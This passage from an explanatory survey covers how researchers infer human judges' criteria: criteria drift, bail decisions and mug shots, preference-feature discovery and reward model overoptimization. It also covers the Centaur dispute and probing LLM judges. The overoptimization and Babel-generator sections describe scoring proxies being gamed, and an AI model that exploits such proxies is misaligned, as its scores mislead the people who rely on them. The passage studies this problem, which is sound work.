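Agreement among automated judges is poor evidence that they have found the raters' criteria. When Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's most confident errors on the seven sets, 96 percent of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50 percent would have done so.

### Criteria that change during grading

All these comparisons assume that the judge has settled criteria. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people sometimes work out their criteria while grading. Nine software practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to check the names of people, companies and other entities that a language model had extracted from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, had users grade some outputs as good or bad, and looked for automatic checks that matched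 the grades.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of mistakes. Participants also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One participant commented, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift.

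Some of this may be clarification rather than a change of mind. All the participants wanted no hashtags in the output, but they meant different things by this. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the tool to leave out Nike, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check that searched for the symbol, and its results matched only the second person's grades. The first realized how the criterion needed to be worded only after grading several outputs.

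Grades can also stop reflecting the grader's current view. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A model fitted to those grades would learn a standard the participant had already abandoned.

In the kidney interviews, four of the 20 participants similarly changed their minds, while explaining their reasoning, about whether a fact mattered. One first rejected working hours as irrelevant, then counted them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Both studies are small, and neither followed people long enough to find out whether their criteria eventually stop changing.

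When a marker's criteria change during grading, the change can look like random error in a fitted model. Suppose a marker grades 100 outputs, of which 40 contain one mistake and 60 contain none, with 20 of the flawed outputs in each half. The marker fails any flawed output among the first 50 but tolerates one mistake in the last 50, so 20 flawed outputs fail and 20 pass. A model that ignores the order predicts a 50 percent chance of failure for every flawed output, a policy the marker never followed. Any fixed rule that uses only the number of mistakes gets at least 20 of the 100 verdicts wrong, even though the marker applied a clear rule throughout each half.

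A model that included the order of grading could separate the two rules. The later rule better predicts the next verdict. But if each new batch of outputs can lead the marker to revise the rule again, the marker's criteria are not fixed, and a model can recover only those the marker held at a particular time, after reading particular outputs.

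## Experiments that change what the judge or the model sees

Records of past verdicts cover only the cases that happened to come up, and in those cases the features that might matter often occur together. An experimenter can vary them separately. To learn whether the invented marker passes essays for their reasons or their length, we could replace the reason in one essay with padding of the same length and hand in both versions. If only the original passes, the marker cares about reasons.

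This approach also separates the two doctors whose records were identical although only one of them responded to how ill the patient looked. Suppose that in a training exercise we add one point to the blood-test score on a random half of the files and leave the patients as they are. Then

effect of the change = average verdict on changed files − average verdict on unchanged files

This comes to about 0.5 for the doctor who responded to looks and 0.8 for the other, whereas the regression on their records gave 0.8 for both. Choosing the files at random makes the two halves alike on average in everything else, including facts that nobody recorded.

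An experiment tests only the features that researchers think to change, and a changed case may be so unrealistic that the judge treats it differently from a real one. Researchers can also run the experiment on a model of the judge. This shows which features change the model's predictions, but the human judge may respond to different features.

### Faces and bail decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used a fitted model to find features that nobody had thought of testing. They had 51,751 arrests from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, with a mug shot for each. About 23 percent of the defendants stayed in jail before trial. The method has five steps:

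1. Train a neural network to predict detention from the mug shot alone.
2. Train another network to generate realistic mug shots of people who don't exist.
3. Take a generated face and change it gradually so that the predicted chance of detention rises or falls. In one pair, the chance is 13 percent for one face and 41 percent for the other.
4. Show such pairs to participants, who guess which face has the higher predicted chance and learn the answer after each guess. Then ask them to describe the difference.
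5. Ask other people to rate real mug shots for that feature, and check whether the ratings correlate with the model's predictions and with actual detention.

The second step keeps the altered pictures realistic. Changing the pixels directly to raise the prediction produces images that no longer look like faces. Pairs of real mug shots would also work poorly, because two real faces differ in many ways that have nothing to do with detention.

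The model that had only the mug shot reached an AUC of 0.625, and one that also had the charge, criminal record, age and sex reached 0.780. Since guessing gives 0.5, the mug shot alone gave about 45 percent of the full model's improvement over chance. That share doesn't measure what the face adds to the other information, because a photograph also reveals a person's sex and rough age. Even the full model explained only about 11 percent of the variance in the decisions.

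The 54 participants who saw the altered pairs started out barely better than chance and were right 67 percent of the time after 30 pairs. Nearly 40 percent of them said the difference was how well-groomed the person looked. To find a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a new model on pairs of detained and released defendants who were equally well-groomed, then repeated the procedure. This time, about 22 percent of the comments described a wide or full face ("heavy-faced" in the paper).

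The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the quarter with the fullest faces than for the quarter with the thinnest. By comparison, the detention rates of people arrested for violent and non-violent offences differed by 4.8 points.

The features still explain little about any one decision, since together they account for about 0.6 percent of the variance. The evidence is weaker for grooming than for full faces. When the analysis includes demographic details, skin tone and impressions such as trustworthiness, the estimated effect of grooming falls by about half, to the edge of statistical significance, while the effect of a full face hardly changes. However, two people's ratings of grooming in the same photograph correlated at only 0.14, and such noisy measurement could hide part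 of a real effect.

People who work with bail judges did not seem to know about either feature. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide, and none mentioned any aspect of the defendant's appearance other than race. A search of this kind can therefore suggest criteria that interviews would miss.

### From a correlation to an experiment

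Ludwig and Mullainathan then asked participants to act as bail judges and choose which of two defendants they would rather detain. Each defendant had a random charge and criminal record, and a generated face randomly altered to look more or less well-groomed, or fuller or thinner. Participants tended to detain the defendant with the worse record, which suggests that they took the task seriously. When the records were equal, they tended to detain the less groomed or thinner-faced defendant. The effect of grooming was as large as moving a defendant 4 percentile points in the ranking of predicted rearrest risk, and the effect of a fuller face was as large as moving a defendant 6 points.

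Because assignment was random, a link between grooming and unrecorded facts cannot explain this result. But the participants were not judges, their decisions sent nobody to jail, and they saw little besides a face and a record. A real bail judge may also read the police report and listen to lawyers. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that the alterations may also have changed something else about the faces.

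In the real cases, unrecorded facts could still explain the gaps. The measure of detention also depends partly on whether defendants could pay bail. They counted as released if the court let them go without payment or if they paid bail within three days of arrest, so a defendant who was granted bail but couldn't raise the money counted as detained. If well-groomed defendants tend to have more money, part of the gap may come from their ability to pay. Both features still predicted detention after an adjustment for how well-off the defendants seemed, but the adjustment relied on people's impressions of the mug shots.

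Another possibility is that judges use the face as a sign of risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan estimated how strongly judges respond to predicted risk of rearrest, then used that estimate to calculate how strongly the face would have to be linked to rearrest to justify the judges' response to it. The required link was nearly twice the one they found among released defendants. They tentatively conclude that the judges are making a mistake, although nobody can observe how many of the jailed defendants would have been rearrested if released.

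They say only a field experiment could settle whether these features influence real judges. Researchers could improve some defendants' grooming before the hearing, or vary the screen size in courts where defendants appear by video.

### What raters of chatbot answers reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, ran a similar search on seven datasets of choices between two answers. In most of them, people had chosen between chatbot answers, but the answers in the Reddit dataset are comments that people wrote. The method first describes how the two answers in each pair differ, and only then uses the choices:

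1. A language model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, and a program subtracts one list from the other.
2. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns 32 features that can rebuild these differences, using about four features for each pair.
3. Another language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. The researchers keep the description only if it also fits new pairs.
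4. A regression estimates how each feature changes the chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

The final step uses the logistic function σ:

P(the first answer is chosen) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

The table gives some of the results, as percentage-point changes in an answer's chance of winning.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
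| LMArena | Headings, lists or bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

The features captured on average 67 percent of a reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, some raters had explained their choices, and 60 percent of these explanations matched at least one feature present in the pair, compared with 33 percent for four features chosen at random from the absent ones. Movva and colleagues report that their method found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as the method of Findeis and colleagues, which asks a language model to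 propose principles.

But these are correlations, and the researchers note in a footnote that the features may not have caused the choices. When they read the examples involving sustainability, the answers seemed to lose because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. The raters were probably judging relevance, and 75 percent of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A developer who saw only the correlation might conclude that they dislike environmentalism. A reward model trained on these choices could also learn to mark down sustainability everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment.

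### Rewriting an answer to change one feature

A researcher can test such a feature by rewriting an answer so that only the feature changes. Language models make the rewriting easy, but they rarely change only one thing. A model asked to shorten an answer may also correct its grammar, and the correction may raise the score.

*RATE* (2024), by David Reber, Victor Veitch and colleagues, deals with this by rewriting twice. Starting with a long answer, a language model first writes a short version, then turns the short version back into a long one. The effect of length is

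score of the second rewrite (long) − score of the first rewrite (short)

Suppose a reward model gives 5.0 to the original, 5.2 to the short rewrite and 5.7 to the long one. Comparing the original with the short rewrite suggests that length lowers the score by 0.2, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that length raises it by 0.5. The second estimate is better if rewriting improved both versions equally in other respects, but the method fails if shortening improves the text in ways that lengthening does not.

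This kind of test shows what the reward model rewards. To learn whether people reward the same thing, the researcher also has to show them the two rewrites.

### Optimisation as a test

If a model had recovered the judge's criteria, the judge should keep preferring items with higher scores. Searching for high scores is a demanding test of this because it also turns up items that the model overrates. Suppose a model's score is the judge's true opinion plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Items that score 4 points above average are then only 2 points above average in the judge's opinion, on average, so the judge still gains, but less than the score suggests. The judge starts to lose when raising the score lowers quality, as when pupils replace arguments with padding because a program rewards length.

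In 2014 Les Perelman, a writing teacher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built the Babel generator, a program that turns a few keywords into essays of grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. Commercial scoring engines gave some of these essays high marks. The engines could still agree well with human markers on ordinary essays because pupils rarely write such nonsense.

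Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the problem with a simulated judge. A large reward model played the human and chose between answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then searched for answers that scored well on a small model. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the search consisted of generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed this curve:

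gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the search has moved from the chatbot's usual answers, and α and β depend on the small reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at d = 2.5 and falls to zero by d = 5. Small reward models with more parameters or more training data did better. Both models received the same text, so hidden context cannot explain the decline. The small models had learned an approximation that worked for ordinary answers but failed for extreme ones.

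One remedy is to collect new verdicts on the answers the search produces, since those are the cases where the proxy and the criterion diverge. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this in a simulated setting. The divergence tended to shrink with each round of retraining, but the answers also tended to improve less each time.

A reward model can also produce bad results because it has learned its raters' preferences correctly. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users often chose an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the users' choices scored 8.9 percent on a safety test where guessing would score 25 percent. The researchers then reversed up to 1,000 choices in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2 percent, while its results on other skills stayed about the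 same. Because the researchers changed only those labels, the labels must have caused much of the unsafe behaviour. A more accurate estimate of the users' criteria would not have made the original model safer.

### The dispute over Centaur

Researchers can also test a model by removing information that people needed for the task. Critics did this with Centaur, a language model trained to predict choices in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues built it and described it in *Nature* in 2025. Its training data contain over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. Centaur receives an experiment's instructions and a transcript of one participant's session so far, then predicts the next choice. It outperformed specialised psychological models on participants it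 had not been trained on, and did well on some new tasks.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested the effect of altering this input. It used the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best, and compared Centaur's predictions with those of the specialised models.

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
|---|---|
| The transcript without the instructions | 4 of 4 |
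| The transcript with an instruction always to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the participant's earlier choices | 2 of 4 |

The paper concludes that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate choices. But Centaur did best with the original text, so it used at least some of the information that the researchers removed.

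Instructing Centaur to answer J is a less informative test than giving it only the earlier choices. The researchers still scored Centaur on what the participants had chosen, and the participants had never received that instruction. If a transcript shows someone choosing K half the time, a good predictor should not switch to J, whether or not it understands the instruction. When given only the earlier choices, Centaur could beat the specialised models on two tasks without any description of what the person was choosing between, so its success on those tasks is poor evidence that it has captured how people weigh the options.

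*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), another critique of Centaur, let it make its own choices in a task where the better-paying option changes partway through. In some runs Centaur never adapted. Yet when the researchers used a simple learning model to generate choices on this task, Centaur predicted them better than the language model it was built from did. A model predicting the next choice in an existing transcript can use earlier choices that already reflect the change, while a model acting alone has only its own earlier choices to follow. The model that imitated human drivers had a similar problem. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur also kept using outdated rules more often than people do.

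Oh and Gobet (2026) give contrary evidence in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, from fourteen smaller models that they trained on Centaur's data. They replaced the details of what participants saw and what feedback they got with generic words, but kept the transcript's layout and the earlier choices. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7 percent of what the models had gained from training and made their predictions worse than chance. Oh and Gobet conclude that earlier choices alone cannot explain the models' success. However, part of the drop may have occurred because the models had never been trained on transcripts with the details missing, and unfamiliar text can disrupt the predictions of a model that normally uses other cues. The smaller models may also work differently from Centaur.

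Oh and Gobet's fourteen models did not transfer well to new experiments. All of them predicted new participants in familiar experiments better than any language model without the special training, but in 18 new experiments only three beat the best model without that training. Oh and Gobet therefore recommend such models for estimating the noise ceiling in familiar kinds of experiment, and do not regard them as theories of how people choose. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, which is close to what Hoffman meant by "paramorphic".

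A model of this kind can still help researchers find a better theory. Centaur's developers examined an experiment in which people chose between two products using experts' ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but a simple written rule got wrong. In these cases, people chose the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. Revising the rule to allow for this made it fit about as well as Centaur while keeping it readable.

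### Looking inside an LLM judge

With an LLM judge, researchers can change the computation as well as the input. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims about a piece of information, such as which of two answers people prefer:

- **It is present.** Someone can predict it from the numbers inside the model.
- **It affects the verdict.** Changing those numbers changes the verdict.
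- **The judge uses it.** The judge relied on it when it reached its own verdict.

To test the first claim, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human choice from a model's internal activations. They tried this with 50 LLM judges on a benchmark designed so that the more attractive-looking answer is the worse one.

| Method | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
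| Verdicts of the LLM judges | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe | 84.6% |
| Probe, after removing length and eight other surface features | 68.6% |
| The same probe, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

Much of the probe's success could come from length, since choosing the shorter answer does nearly as well. The fourth row is better evidence that the judges contain relevant information that their verdicts don't reflect, though it rules out only the nine features the researchers measured as explanations. The probe also had an advantage over the judges because it learned from human choices on the same benchmark. In that respect it is another fitted model of the human judges, and it could rely on a proxy, as a model of essay scores could.

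The probe's advantage depends on the benchmark. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the best probe agreed with people 72 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for verdicts averaged over both orders of the answers. But on one set of helpfulness and harmlessness choices, the averaged verdicts did better. When LLM judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, reading their internal numbers gave no advantage.

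Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 41 model judges by copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checking whether the verdict flipped. In the typical judge, copying began to flip the verdict reliably about 58 percent of the way through the network's layers. A direct reading of the layers did not match the final verdict until about 91 percent. The activations in the middle layers can therefore affect the verdict before anyone can easily read it from them.

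Mukherjee and Sitaram do not claim to have shown the third. An artificial change might affect the verdict by a route that the judge doesn't normally use. The first two kinds of evidence were also barely correlated (0.06), as judges whose verdicts could be changed at an earlier layer did not gain more from a probe. An LLM judge may therefore contain a good measure of whether an essay gives reasons and still base its verdict on length.
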